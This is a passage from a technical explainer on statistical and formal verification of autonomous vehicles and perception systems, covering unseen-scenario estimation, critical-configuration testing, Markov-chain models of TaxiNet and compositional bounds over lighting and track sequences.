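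A low dispersion is less reassuring when there are many parameters. With ten parameters, an empty box can span 63% of each one's range and still occupy only 1% of the total volume.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

The measures above need a complete list of classes. When the list is incomplete, engineers can use their recordings to estimate how often something new will appear.

Suppose they sort 10,000 independently sampled scenes into classes, and 37 of the classes appear exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the probability that the next scene belongs to an unseen class is

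37/10,000 = 0.37%.

The reason is that a scene removed at random can be treated as the next observation. Its class would be missing from the other 9,999 scenes only if it appeared exactly once in the full set, and the chance of picking such a scene is 37 in 10,000.

The estimate is a special case of a formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. *Two Questions about Data-Oriented Parsing*, a paper on the automatic analysis of sentences, gives it as

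*r*\* = (*r* + 1) *N*ᵣ₊₁/*N*ᵣ,

where *N*ᵣ is the number of classes seen *r* times and *r*\* is a corrected count for each of them. For unseen classes, *r* is 0 and the corrected count is *N*₁/*N*₀. Multiplying by the number of unseen classes, *N*₀, and dividing by the number of observations, *N*, gives *N*₁/*N*. The unknown *N*₀ cancels out, so engineers can estimate the total probability of all unseen classes without knowing how many there are.

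The 0.37% is the chance of meeting a new class, not the chance of failing in it. New classes could add anything from zero to 0.37 percentage points to the car's failure probability, depending on how often it fails in them. The estimate also doesn't measure how severe a failure would be, so engineers have to assess frequency and harm separately. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) measures frequency by searching driving data for combinations of tags, such as a slower leading vehicle, and counting how often each combination occurs per hour.

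If *w*ᵢ is the probability of known class *i*, *p*ᵢ the failure probability within it and *u* the probability of an unseen class, the overall failure probability is at most

Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ + *u*.

If failures in known classes contribute 0.1%, the total could be as high as about 0.47%, mostly from untested classes. This estimate has no confidence level because 0.37% is itself an estimate of *u*.

The estimate can also be badly wrong if the scenes are not independent. Suppose a camera records a scene every half-second and each encounter lasts five seconds. Every class then appears about ten times in a row, so almost none appears exactly once, and the estimate falls to nearly zero no matter how many classes are missing. Counting each encounter once avoids this. The recordings must also come from the conditions in which the system will operate, and EASA, the European aviation regulator, requires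 representative data.

### How much data a complete catalogue needs

Hauer and colleagues asked how many scenarios engineers must record before they can claim to have tested every type. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* that the method treats each recorded scenario as a random draw, like a coupon added to a collection. A computer simulates many collections to find how many draws are needed to obtain every type with a chosen certainty.

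If all scenario types are equally common, it takes about 50 random draws to be 95% certain of seeing each of ten types at least once, and about 750 draws for 100 types. It takes more if some types are rarer than others, because the rarest type is usually the last to appear.

Hauer and colleagues allow for an unknown scenario type by adding an imaginary one, whose probability the engineers choose. If the engineers choose 0.1%, they need about 3,000 draws just to have a 95% chance of seeing that type, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. The claim of completeness therefore applies only to types at least as common as the imaginary one, and a type that occurs once in a million scenarios could easily be missing.

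Roßberg and colleagues applied the method to highD, a public dataset of highway traffic. They used a neural network to group similar scenes automatically, whereas experts usually define scenario types by hand. They produced several catalogues with different numbers of categories and found a trade-off between the quality of the grouping and the amount of data needed for completeness. Broad categories take less data to cover, but each one may mix easy situations with dangerous ones.

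The network received only the positions and speeds of vehicles, so it would put icy-road and dry-road scenes in the same category if the vehicles moved the same way. Even a complete catalogue would therefore not show whether the recordings included ice.

### Carrying results from hard cases to easier ones

Instead of sampling every class widely, testers can concentrate on the hardest cases and assume that a system that passes them will also pass easier ones. Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist known for his work on formal verification, and several colleagues developed this idea into *critical-configuration testing*. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, reason as follows:

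1. An autopilot reacts only to nearby traffic, and road rules limit which vehicles it must avoid. Testers can therefore split a journey into simple situations, such as merging, changing lanes and crossing a junction.
2. In each situation, two other vehicles matter most. One is ahead of the car, and the other is arriving on a road or lane that crosses or joins the car's route.
3. The hardest lawful case is the one in which the arriving vehicle travels at the speed limit and the vehicle ahead is stationary.
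4. From the car's acceleration and braking, testers calculate the smallest gaps that still allow it to go safely.
5. They test the autopilot with gaps close to these values.
6. If it goes safely, they infer that it will also do so when either gap is larger.

For a junction where the car must give way, the smallest safe gaps are

*x*ₐ = *v*ₗ × *T* and *x*_f = *B*(*v*).

Here *x*ₐ is the arriving vehicle's distance from the junction, *v*ₗ is the speed limit, *T* is the time the car needs to clear the junction, *v* is its speed as it leaves, *B*(*v*) is its braking distance from that speed, and *x*_f is the clear road beyond the junction.

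In measurements of Apollo, an open-source autopilot, for example, a car travelling at 5 metres per second about 6 metres before a 24-metre-wide junction needed 3.8 seconds to clear it and left at 11.1 metres per second. A vehicle approaching at 80 kilometres per hour covers about 84 metres in that time, and the Apollo car then needs about 20 metres to stop. If the Apollo car crosses safely with 84 metres to the approaching vehicle and 20 metres of space ahead, step 6 predicts that it will also cross safely when those gaps are 150 and 60 metres.

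One case is at least as easy as another if every manoeuvre that is safe in the harder case is also safe in the easier one. For example, a manoeuvre that works with an 84-metre gap also works with a 150-metre gap, but the autopilot might choose a different manoeuvre when the gap is larger. Step 6 therefore needs a further assumption, called rationality, that an autopilot that succeeds in one case will also succeed in every easier case.

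In 2024, Li and colleagues tested four open autopilots, Apollo, Autoware, Carla and LGSVL, in simulation. They found 3,962 defects in 14,506 test cases, a rate of 27.3%.

| Situation | Test cases | Cases with a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | 4,687 | 16.7% |
| Changing lanes | 5,967 | 21.5% |
| Junction with a yield sign | 3,622 | 50.2% |
| Junction with traffic lights | 230 | 34.8% |

The defects included collisions, broken traffic rules and software failures. Many occurred when an autopilot switched from waiting to going, often because it overestimated how quickly the car could clear the danger area. LGSVL stopped inside the junction in every traffic-light test. Autoware had no defects in the lane-change tests, but only because it stayed in its lane in all 381.

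The 27.3% depends on which gaps the researchers tested. They chose difficult ones and added more tests wherever an autopilot's behaviour changed, so the figure does not estimate how often these autopilots would fail on the road.

### Learned autopilots can fail easier cases

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) applied the method to InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive, four autopilots that rely on neural networks for most of the driving task. They found safety problems in all four, including accidents and unintended changes of route.

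Their next paper, *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025), tested the assumption behind step 6 by looking for cases in which an autopilot succeeded with certain gaps but failed unsafely when the gaps were larger. Five of the eight autopilots failed this way, including all four learned ones.

| Autopilot | Design | Situation | Unsafe failures in easier cases, as a share of tests |
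|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Conventional modules | Changing lanes | 3.9% |
| InterFuser | Learned | Merging | 1.7% |
| InterFuser | Learned | Changing lanes | 3.8% |
| MILE | Learned | Traffic lights | 7.3% |
| Transfuser | Learned | Merging | 4.2% |
| LMDrive | Learned | Merging | 4.9% |

These percentages are low, but step 6 is a claim about every easier case, so one counterexample invalidates the inference for that autopilot. The results don't show that the other three autopilots satisfy the assumption either. Autoware, for example, never changed lanes, so it could not succeed in a hard lane change and then fail in an easier one.

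Irrelevant changes also affected the learned systems. LMDrive merged safely ahead of a car that was 35 metres from the merge point. With a second car 10 metres behind the first, LMDrive waited for both to pass, although merging ahead of the first car was still just as safe. Waiting was harmless here, but it shows that the system's decision can depend on something irrelevant to the ordering of difficulty.

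Testers can still use the ordering to find failures, and they can check the inference by sampling the easier cases at random. By the rule of three, 300 random tests without a failure would put a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1% on the failure rate in those cases. Even at 1.7%, the lowest failure rate in the table, 300 random tests would have had a more than 99% chance of including at least one failure. But random sampling can only support a statistical claim, rather than a claim about every easier case, and it requires many more tests than testing the hard cases alone.

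Li and colleagues also found that success from one starting point does not guarantee success from later points on the same path. In the 2024 measurements, Apollo needed 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. During that stop, it had slowed to 15 metres per second with 20.4 metres left, but when a test began at 15 metres per second, it needed 31.7 metres. The braking force depended on how long the car had already been braking, which cannot be determined from its position and speed. In the 2025 study, seven of the eight autopilots had this problem when braking, and all eight had a similar problem when accelerating. It is therefore a mistake to count every position and speed along a successful run as covered.

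All eight programs are open software running in simulators, and the four learned ones are research systems, so the results don't give a failure rate for commercial cars. They do show that developers need to test the assumption on their own system before relying on it.

### Passing by luck

The 2025 paper also argues that a successful test may add nothing to coverage. In its example, two cars approach a merge at the same constant speed and collide only if their distances from the merge point differ by 10 metres or less. Suppose the car under test starts 50 metres away, and the other is equally likely to start anywhere up to 200 metres away. A car that ignored all other traffic would still pass 90% of the time. Li and colleagues therefore count a test as relevant only if the car has to change its speed to pass.

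Repetition can inflate results in the same way. Another research group's tool produced 52 accidents in 330 simulated scenarios, but Li and colleagues report that only four of the accidents were distinct. The others differed only in objects that should not have affected the car's decisions.

They extend the argument to industry statistics on incidents per mile, which they think may be superficial because many miles involve no conflict with other traffic. This is a fair objection to a raw mileage total, but a weaker one to Waymo's comparison with human drivers, who also drive many uneventful miles.

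*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) concludes more generally from this work that strong guarantees of safe behaviour remain out of reach for learned systems, and that developers cannot expect to match the assurance available for conventional critical systems. Engineers can measure how much of a conventional program their tests have exercised by counting its lines or branches, but Sifakis finds no equivalent measure for neural networks. Nor can they deduce safety from the worst cases alone, because the earlier experiments he relies on show that learned systems can fail in easier ones. Those experiments do not affect statistical bounds from random tests, which do not assume that a system that passes hard cases will also pass easier ones.

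### Generating tests from a model of traffic

The VIVAS framework, funded by the European Space Agency, generates scenarios automatically from a simplified model. Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta (2025) applied it to highway driving in *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*. Their model has three lanes and three cars, with the car under test in the middle lane. It represents traffic on a three-by-three grid centred on that car, leaving eight cells for the other two.

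Each scenario specifies the positions of the two other cars at one moment and again later, which gives 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations. The researchers selected 144 of them, partly by leaving out mirror images.

The framework then works in four stages:

1. It asks a *model checker*, a program that searches all possible behaviours of a model, to prove that a chosen scenario can never happen.
2. If the scenario is possible, the model checker finds a counterexample, which is a sequence of movements that produces it.
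3. The framework converts this sequence into runs in the Carla driving simulator, with four kinds of weather and three sets of starting positions.
4. A monitor checks whether the car drove safely and whether the planned scenario actually took place.

The final check is necessary because the driving software may not behave as the model predicted. If the car brakes earlier than predicted, for example, another vehicle may never reach its planned cell. Goyal and colleagues therefore distinguish *abstract coverage*, the share of chosen scenarios that the model checker can produce, from *concrete coverage*, the share that actually occur in the simulator. A safe run does not count towards concrete coverage if the planned scenario did not occur.

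VIVAS does not assume that success in one scenario carries over to an easier one. But it treats all positions within a cell alike, and a cell covers many metres of road. Critical-configuration testing examines exact distances more closely, but only in a few types of situation. Each VIVAS scenario also specifies only two stages of traffic, whereas proofs over scenario sequences can cover more stages.

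Even 100% concrete coverage would mean only that the tests included the 144 chosen scenarios, or 3.5% of the 4,096 combinations. Those combinations represent a small part of highway driving. The model has no pedestrians, debris or oncoming traffic, and its other cars never crash into anything. It treats cars as points and lanes as having no width. The simulator's weather changes the camera images but not the tyres' grip. The four chosen driving programs travel at up to 5 metres per second (18 kilometres per hour).

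Engineers can add something they know is missing from the model, such as debris. They cannot calculate what share of the real world the model includes, because that would require a complete list of real situations. For example, a catalogue could easily omit the shadow that disturbed the taxiing aircraft on clear afternoons. If it listed times of day and types of cloud separately, tests could cover every entry without including a clear afternoon. Even if it listed every combination of the two, it would have no entry for the shadow.

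## Building a formal model from recorded behaviour

Engineers can use a model of how the system moves from one state to the next to deduce what will happen in untested scenarios. They cannot do this from a list of passed tests, because it contains no rule connecting one test to another. Suppose an aircraft drifts from the left of the centreline to the centre in one recorded taxiing run and from the centre to the right in another, but no recorded run crosses from left to right. If the aircraft's next movement depends only on its current state, engineers can join the start of the first run to the end of the second and conclude that the aircraft could drift all the way across.

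Joining two recordings at a shared state works only if the state includes everything that affects what happens next. Apollo's braking force also depended on how long the car had been braking, so joining recordings where the car had the same position and speed could give a false prediction.

Models can also reveal faults that arise between components. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, describe a self-driving car with three simple parts: a path planner, a safety system that braked when the car strayed from its path near an obstacle, and a controller that limited steering at low speed. On a tight turn towards a concrete barrier, the car could not steer sharply enough to follow its path. The safety system then slowed the car, which limited the steering further, and the car could get stuck in the middle of an intersection. They warn that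 such faults are very hard to find by testing, and that a proof applies to the model, not the actual system.

### Turning TaxiNet's errors into a Markov chain

Engineers cannot write down equations for every image a camera might take. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore replaced the camera and TaxiNet with an *abstraction*, a simplified model that keeps the behaviour relevant to the specification. They built it from recorded errors:

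1. They divided the aircraft's true position into five cells (far left, left, centre, right and far right) and its true heading into three (left, straight and right). Anything beyond 8 metres or 35 degrees was an error state.
2. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images labelled with the true position and heading, and sorted its estimates into the same cells.
3. For each true cell, they counted how often TaxiNet chose each estimated cell.
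4. They divided each count by the total for that true cell to get a probability.
5. They wrote the controller and the aircraft's movement as rules about cells, and joined these rules to the probabilities.

For example, TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 4,748 of the 7,035 images in which the aircraft was heading straight, which gives a probability of 67.5%.

| True heading | Images | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
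|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The result is a *Markov chain*, a model with a set of states and fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. If *α*(*s*, *y*) is the probability that TaxiNet gives estimate *y* in true state *s*, *g* is the controller and *f* the dynamics, the probability of moving from *s* to *s*′ is

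*P*(*s*, *s*′) = Σ *α*(*s*, *y*), summing over every estimate *y* for which *f*(*s*, *g*(*y*)) = *s*′.

When an aircraft is on the centreline and heading straight, TaxiNet estimates its position as central with probability 84.2%, to the right with 14.8% and to the left with 1.0%. Combining these with the heading probabilities gives a 61% chance that the controller keeps straight, 27% that it turns right and 12% that it turns left, so the total chance of an unnecessary turn is 39%.

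In this coarse model, an unnecessary right turn puts the aircraft to the right of the line and heading right. From there it has a 76% chance of straightening up, a 20% chance of continuing to the far right and a 3.7% chance of turning right again, which exceeds the heading limit. The chance of a second left turn after an unnecessary left turn is only about 0.004%, because TaxiNet rarely misjudges a left heading. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may explain the difference.

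### What a model checker computes

A *probabilistic model checker* is a program that calculates the probability of an event in such a model. Păsăreanu and colleagues used one called PRISM to find the probability that the aircraft ever reaches an error state within a set number of steps. If *hₖ*(*s*) is the probability of reaching an error within *k* steps from state *s*, then *h*₀ is 1 for error states and 0 for all others. For every other state,

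*hₖ*₊₁(*s*) = Σ *P*(*s*, *s*′) *hₖ*(*s*′), summing over every next state *s*′.

With the published probabilities, an aircraft that starts on the centreline, heading straight, has a 0.9% chance of leaving the taxiway and a 1.7% chance of exceeding the heading limit within three steps. Within ten steps, these chances rise to about 8% and 10%. The model stops at whichever error comes first.

The calculation includes every possible sequence of steps, including unrecorded ones. There are more than 200 trillion sequences of 30 steering commands, but the program doesn't list them, because sequences that reach the same state share the rest of the calculation. One query with a 30-step limit took less than 0.1 seconds on a laptop.

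### What the chain assumes between images

The chain treats each image as a new random draw. When the aircraft is at the centre, TaxiNet's estimate of its position is wrong in 15.8% of images, so the chain gives about a 0.01% chance of five errors in a row. But if the cause is a shadow that lasts for the whole run, one error makes the next much more likely. In the extreme case where 15.8% of runs have such a shadow and the others have none, the table of counts would be the same as with independent errors, but the chance of five in a row would be 15.8%.

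Pooling images from different lighting conditions has this effect. In a later model, Watson and colleagues calculated an error probability of up to 30.7% over 40 steps from pooled images, compared with 3.0% from bright images and 55.1% from dark ones. The pooled model in effect redraws the lighting at every step, so its figure does not apply to a run that is bright or dark throughout. Watson and colleagues counted position and heading errors together, so these figures are not directly comparable with those above.

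Păsăreanu and colleagues treated the two errors as independent to keep the model simple. They also gave every position within a cell the same probabilities, so an aircraft at one edge of a cell behaves the same in the model as one at the opposite edge. The movement rules did not come from recordings, and they left checking the models against hardware simulations to future work.

### Intervals in place of single estimates

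Even if all these assumptions hold, the probabilities are estimates from a finite number of images. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a second program, FACT, to calculate confidence intervals for the final result. Within two hours, FACT could not complete the calculation for limits above four steps. Even reaching four steps required removing every transition that was never observed, such as TaxiNet estimating a left heading as right. If no such error occurs in 2,101 images, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.14% on its probability. In the one case where they could compare results with and without these transitions, the difference was very small.

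An *interval Markov model* instead gives each transition a range of probabilities, and the model checker finds the combination within those ranges that is worst for safety. If the cells are too coarse to determine where the system goes next, the checker also assumes the worst of the possible next cells.

The probability estimated from the least data can contribute most of the uncertainty in a model's result. Suppose a robot approaching a glass door collides with it only if it fails to detect the door at 10 metres and again at 3 metres. The developers have 1,000 images from 10 metres, with 100 misses, but only 20 from 3 metres, with one miss. The estimated collision probability is 10% × 5% = 0.5%. For an upper bound with 95% confidence, they can multiply the 97.5% upper confidence limits for the two miss rates, 12.0% and 24.9%, which gives 3.0%.

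| Images at 10 metres | Images at 3 metres | Estimated collision probability | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (100 misses) | 20 (1 miss) | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| 10,000 (1,000 misses) | 20 (1 miss) | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 (100 misses) | 1,000 (50 misses) | 0.5% | 0.8% |

Adding 9,000 images from 10 metres hardly improves the bound, while adding 980 from 3 metres cuts it by almost three quarters. The TaxiNet data have a similar weakness. They include 4,084 images from the central cell but only 398 from the far left and 629 from the far right, the two cells from which the aircraft can leave the taxiway.

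A model with many cells also needs very high confidence in each one. For 95% confidence that 100 intervals are all correct, each needs 99.95% confidence, which makes it wider. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) accepts the wider intervals because its method, which checks a system's actions while the system operates, needs a guarantee that holds for finite samples.

### Differences within a cell

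A confidence interval covers the average detection probability in a cell, but a detector may work much better at one end of the cell than the other. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) addressed this for automatic emergency braking by fitting a smooth curve of detection probability against distance and measuring how much it rose or fell within each cell. They then widened the cell's interval by that amount in both directions.

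The model was built from 181,000 images recorded in the Carla simulator as a car approached a parked one at 6 metres per second. In 500 test runs of the braking system, starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, the car crashed 330 times (66%). The full model's range included the observed crash rate for every cell size tested. Without the extra widening, the range included it only when the cells were small. The range from a model with single estimates instead of intervals never included it.

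The guarantee holds only if the true detection probability varies within a cell by no more than the fitted curve does. Cleaveland and colleagues say that this condition largely held in their experiments, but they have not proved when it will hold. They recorded the images at a much lower speed than in the braking tests, so their model also assumes that detection depends on distance and not on speed.

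Smaller cells reduce the variation within each cell but need more data in total. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) show how much cell size can matter. They modelled a simulated agent that had to reach a target without hitting a barrier, and calculated a lower bound on its probability of success.

| Cell width | Guaranteed probability of success |
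|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.6% |
| 0.8 | 6.7% |
| 0.75 | 69.5% |
| 0.5 | 99.98% |

The agent was the same in every row, so a low bound can result from a coarse model as well as from an unsafe system. The finest model divided two dimensions into 576 cells, with 200 position estimates in each cell. At the same resolution, six dimensions would need about 191 million cells. Peper and colleagues identify this growth in the number of cells as their method's main limitation.

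They guarantee, with a stated confidence in the data, that at least a stated proportion of runs will succeed. However, their published algorithm divides the allowed error among the possible estimates within each cell but not among the cells, so a stated 95% confidence applies to each cell separately. Cleaveland and colleagues do divide the allowed error among the cells.

### Building a model when the dynamics are unknown

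The methods above assume that engineers know the controller and the physical dynamics. Coppola's doctoral thesis, *Abstraction Learning with Guarantees* (Delft University of Technology, 2026), builds models from recorded outputs alone. Part of the thesis covers deterministic systems, which always behave the same way from the same starting state. Each recording starts from a random state and consists of a short sequence of outputs, such as the region the system is in.

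The method cuts every recording into overlapping pieces of a fixed length and uses them as the model's states. One piece can follow another if the end of the first matches the beginning of the second, which Coppola compares to dominoes. Suppose a robot's recordings are "corridor, corridor, doorway, room" and "room, doorway, corridor, corridor". With pieces of length two, "corridor, doorway" can lead to "doorway, corridor", so the model allows the robot to turn back at the doorway, which it never did in the recordings. Pieces of length three rule this out because no recording contains "corridor, doorway, corridor". Longer pieces make the model more precise but require more recordings.

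If the model contains every piece that a new run produces, it also contains that run. The scenario theory described earlier gives an upper bound on the probability that a new run contains an unrecorded piece. The bound depends on the smallest number of recordings that would produce the same list of pieces as the full set. For example, if ten of 1,000 recordings would be enough, then with 95% confidence, at most about 2.2% of new runs of the same length will contain an unrecorded piece.

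If a model checker then proves that every run in the model is safe, at most about 2.2% of real runs can be unsafe. Counting failures directly would give a tighter bound, since 1,000 runs without a failure limit the failure probability to about 0.3%. But that bound covers only the specification the testers checked. Engineers can use the model to check many specifications without new recordings, including ones they think of later.

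The guarantee covers only runs no longer than the recorded ones. A robot that stays safe for 20 steps may reach a region on step 21 that no recording included. Coppola gives conditions under which the guarantee extends to longer runs, but these conditions require some knowledge of the dynamics. Other researchers record single steps and join them into longer runs. This also requires knowledge of the system, such as a limit on how quickly nearby states can move apart, because after one step the system's states no longer follow the distribution the researchers sampled from.

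### Inferring automata from traces

Engineers can also use recorded sequences of events, called *traces*, to infer an *automaton*, a diagram of states and the events that lead from one to another. One common approach starts with a separate branch for every trace and then merges states that seem to allow the same sequences of later events.

Suppose a drone's log contains two flights:

- take off, cruise, land
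- take off, cruise, avoid obstacle, cruise, land

If the software merges the two cruising states, the automaton contains a loop that allows the drone to avoid any number of obstacles before landing. This generalisation is reasonable if the drone is in the same condition after avoiding an obstacle as it was before, but not if each manoeuvre uses so much battery power that a third is impossible. The software cannot account for that limit because the log does not record the battery level.

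Merging too many states gives the model behaviour that the drone cannot perform, which can cause false alarms. It can also hide the drone's limited endurance if the specification requires the drone to keep avoiding obstacles. Merging too few states leaves a model that is little more than a list of the recorded flights. If no trace contains a lost radio signal, the automaton has no transition for one, so a proof that the drone always lands safely does not cover that event.

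Active learning reduces this problem by letting the software choose new sequences to try on the system. A finite set of tests can confirm that the automaton is correct if the system is deterministic, testers can reset it, and they know the maximum number of states it can have. Without a known maximum, the system could behave differently on a sequence one event longer than any tested. A physical system with a learned perception component rarely satisfies these conditions, because the same sequence of events can produce different images.

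### Probabilities that vary between environments

A Markov chain with fixed probabilities describes one environment. In another building, the same robot might slip more often or miss more doors. Engineers can represent this by keeping the same states and possible transitions but making the probabilities depend on unknown *parameters*, such as the chance of slipping. Each building then has its own parameter values, and the robot must use the same policy in every building without knowing their values.

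For a policy chosen in advance, engineers can reach a conclusion about unseen parameter values in three steps:

1. They sample 72 buildings at random and record transitions in each.
2. They build an interval model of each building, with 99.965% confidence, and calculate a lower bound on the policy's probability of success there.
3. If all 72 bounds are at least 90%, they conclude that the policy would succeed at least 90% of the time in at least 95% of buildings from the same source.

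The conclusion has 95% confidence. The chance that any of the 72 interval models is wrong is at most 2.5%. If more than 5% of buildings fell below the 90% level, the chance of drawing 72 that all meet it would also be less than 2.5%.

Unlike the earlier test of 300 clean runs in each hospital, this method bounds the success probability in each building, and the calculation already accounts for the chance that the data are unusually favourable.

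The engineers don't need to know how the parameters vary from building to building, but they assume that every new building has the same states and possible transitions. If a new building has a moving walkway that can carry the robot backwards, and the model has no such transition, no parameter values can make the model describe that building.

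## Extending the model to untested sequences and conditions

A Markov chain built from images taken in sunlight predicts how an aircraft will taxi in sunlight. A real trip may take the aircraft into the shade of a terminal and out again, and developers cannot record every such sequence. If each stretch of a trip can be bright or dark, ten stretches have 1,024 possible sequences. Watson and colleagues build a separate model for each lighting condition and calculate what happens when one condition follows another.

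The calculation assumes that the aircraft's behaviour depends only on its current state and the current light. This would be false if, for example, the camera took several seconds to adjust after leaving bright sunlight.

### Summarising a scenario

In this method a scenario is a fixed number of steps in one condition. For the taxiing aircraft it lasts 20 steps. The aircraft is in one of 15 safe states, which combine five positions with three headings, or in an error state that it never leaves. Two sets of numbers then summarise the scenario:

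- The matrix *A* gives the probability of starting in each safe state and finishing in each safe state.
- The vector *b* gives the probability of reaching the error state at any point in the scenario, for each starting state.

*A* and *b* are parts of *P*²⁰, where *P* is the table of one-step probabilities for that condition's Markov chain. These probabilities come from counts of TaxiNet's estimates.

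Let *x* be the list of probabilities that the aircraft starts in each safe state. The probability of an error is *x*·*b*, and *xA* gives the probability of finishing in each safe state. When a second scenario follows the first, the summary of the pair is

(*A*₁*A*₂, *b*₁ + *A*₁*b*₂).

The term *A*₁*b*₂ is the probability of surviving the first scenario and then failing in the second. The result has the same form as the original summaries, so a third scenario can be added in the same way. If the order of the scenarios is known, the answer is exact within the model.

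Watson and colleagues illustrate the method with a system that has only two safe states:

| Starting state | Finishes in state 1 | Finishes in state 2 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| State 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Suppose the system starts in state 1 with probability 0.7 and in state 2 with probability 0.3. The chance of an error in the first round is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. The system finishes the round in state 1 with probability 0.48 and in state 2 with probability 0.35. A second round adds 0.48 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.131, so the chance of an error in two rounds is 0.301.

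### The taxiing aircraft in changing light

TaxiNet is far less accurate on dark images than on bright ones, and it makes different mistakes. When the aircraft was on the centreline and pointing straight, TaxiNet estimated position and heading correctly in 964 bright images and estimated a left heading in 44. In the dark, it was correct in 499 images and estimated a left heading in 621. The controller responds to a false left heading by steering right, so this error tends to push the aircraft the same way each time.

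The table gives the highest probability of an error over two scenarios, or 40 steps, for two kinds of start. A "nominal" start means at least a 90% chance that the aircraft is centred and pointing straight. A "near centre" start means at least a 90% chance that it is not in either of the two outermost positions, whatever its heading. The calculation assigns the remaining probability wherever it makes an error most likely.

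| First scenario | Second scenario | Nominal start | Near centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% | 9.9% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% | 57.0% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% | 69.4% |
| Pooled | Pooled | 30.7% | 46.2% |

The pooled model in effect redraws the lighting at every step. From a nominal start, its figure is lower than that of every sequence that includes a dark scenario, so a developer who relied on it would underestimate the danger of three of the four sequences.

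The order of the scenarios matters most when the aircraft starts near the centre but may be pointing the wrong way. If the bright scenario comes first, the aircraft can usually straighten up before it gets dark.

The starting state also strongly affects the chance of an error. Over two bright scenarios, an aircraft that starts centred and straight has a 0.9% chance of an error, compared with 22.1% for one that starts at the far right and heading further right. Over a single dark scenario, the chances are 30.1% and 82.9%.

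Developers can also choose an acceptable error probability and find which starting positions and headings satisfy it. A limit of 5% over two bright scenarios would rule out starting in either outermost position, or starting off the centreline while pointing away from it.

### A bound for any order

Calculating every sequence separately becomes impractical as trips get longer, and developers may not know in advance how long a trip will be. Watson and colleagues therefore look for a condition *φ* on the starting probabilities that meets two requirements for every scenario on the list:

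1. From any start that satisfies *φ*, the probability of an error during the scenario is at most *ε*.
2. If no error occurs, the probabilities of the finishing states also satisfy *φ*.

The second requirement makes *φ* an *invariant*, a condition that still holds after each scenario. Every scenario then begins under the same condition as the previous one and has at least a 1 − *ε* chance of ending safely. For *k* scenarios in any order,

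probability of an error ≤ 1 − (1 − *ε*)*ᵏ*.

In the two-state example, let *φ* require that neither state has a probability above 0.7. The two extreme starts are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). If the system survives one round, these become about (0.58, 0.42) and (0.37, 0.63). Every start between the extremes gives a result between these two, so the condition is invariant.

The paper mistakenly gives *ε* as 0.15 for this example. The start (0.7, 0.3) satisfies *φ* and has an error probability of 0.17, so *ε* must be at least 0.17. A value of 0.15 would be correct if state 1 had a starting probability of at most 0.5.

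With *ε* = 0.17, the bound for two rounds is 1 − 0.83² = 0.311, slightly above the exact value of 0.301. After ten rounds, the bound is 0.845 and the exact value is 0.802. The bound is higher because it assumes the worst starting state in every round, while a system that survives becomes more likely to be in the safer state 2.

For a larger system, developers need a way to find *φ*. Watson and colleagues choose a value of *ε* and let *φ* include every start from which each scenario has an error probability of at most *ε*. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of mathematical conditions can all be true at once, then tests whether *φ* is invariant. If *φ* is not invariant, they try a higher *ε*.

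For bright scenarios alone, *ε* = 1% works, which gives a bound of 9.6% for ten scenarios. For bright and dark scenarios in any order, *ε* is 30.6%, and the bound is 51.8% for two scenarios, 83.9% for five and 97.4% for ten.

The 51.8% is consistent with the 55.1% in the table for two dark scenarios because the two figures assume different starting probabilities. The table allows a 10% chance that the aircraft starts in the most dangerous state, which gives an error probability of about 35% in the first dark scenario. Those starting probabilities do not satisfy *φ*, so the bound does not cover them. Before using the bound, developers must show that the aircraft's actual starting probabilities satisfy *φ*.

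### A race car on tracks nobody has built

The second case study is a simulated model race car that steers using lidar. Each scenario is a left turn, a right turn or a straight section of track. An error means hitting a wall or failing to finish the section within 30 steps. These are the highest error probabilities for five tracks, given at least a 90% chance that the car starts centred and facing forwards:

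| Track | Error probability |
|---|---|
| Four straights | 0% |
| Right, straight, straight, right | 6.0% |
| Four right turns | 6.9% |
| Four left turns | 33.8% |
| Right, straight, straight, left | 51.4% |

The last track has only one left turn but is more dangerous than four left turns in a row. The first three sections can account for at most 6 percentage points of the 51.4%, because the second track begins with the same three sections. The car must therefore fail at the final left turn in about half of the runs that reach it, although it fails at most 33.8% of the time on a left turn from a good start. This is probably because the earlier sections leave the car badly placed for the turn. A separate failure rate for each kind of section would not capture this effect, but the matrix *A* does because it records where the car ends up.

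The any-order bounds vary greatly with the sections allowed:

- On tracks made only of straights, *ε* is zero, so the model predicts no errors however long the track is.
- With straights and right turns, *ε* is 13%. The bound for four sections is 42.7%, far above the 6.0% and 6.9% in the table.
- Once left turns are allowed, the lowest useful *ε* they found is 74%. The bound reaches 93.2% after only two sections.

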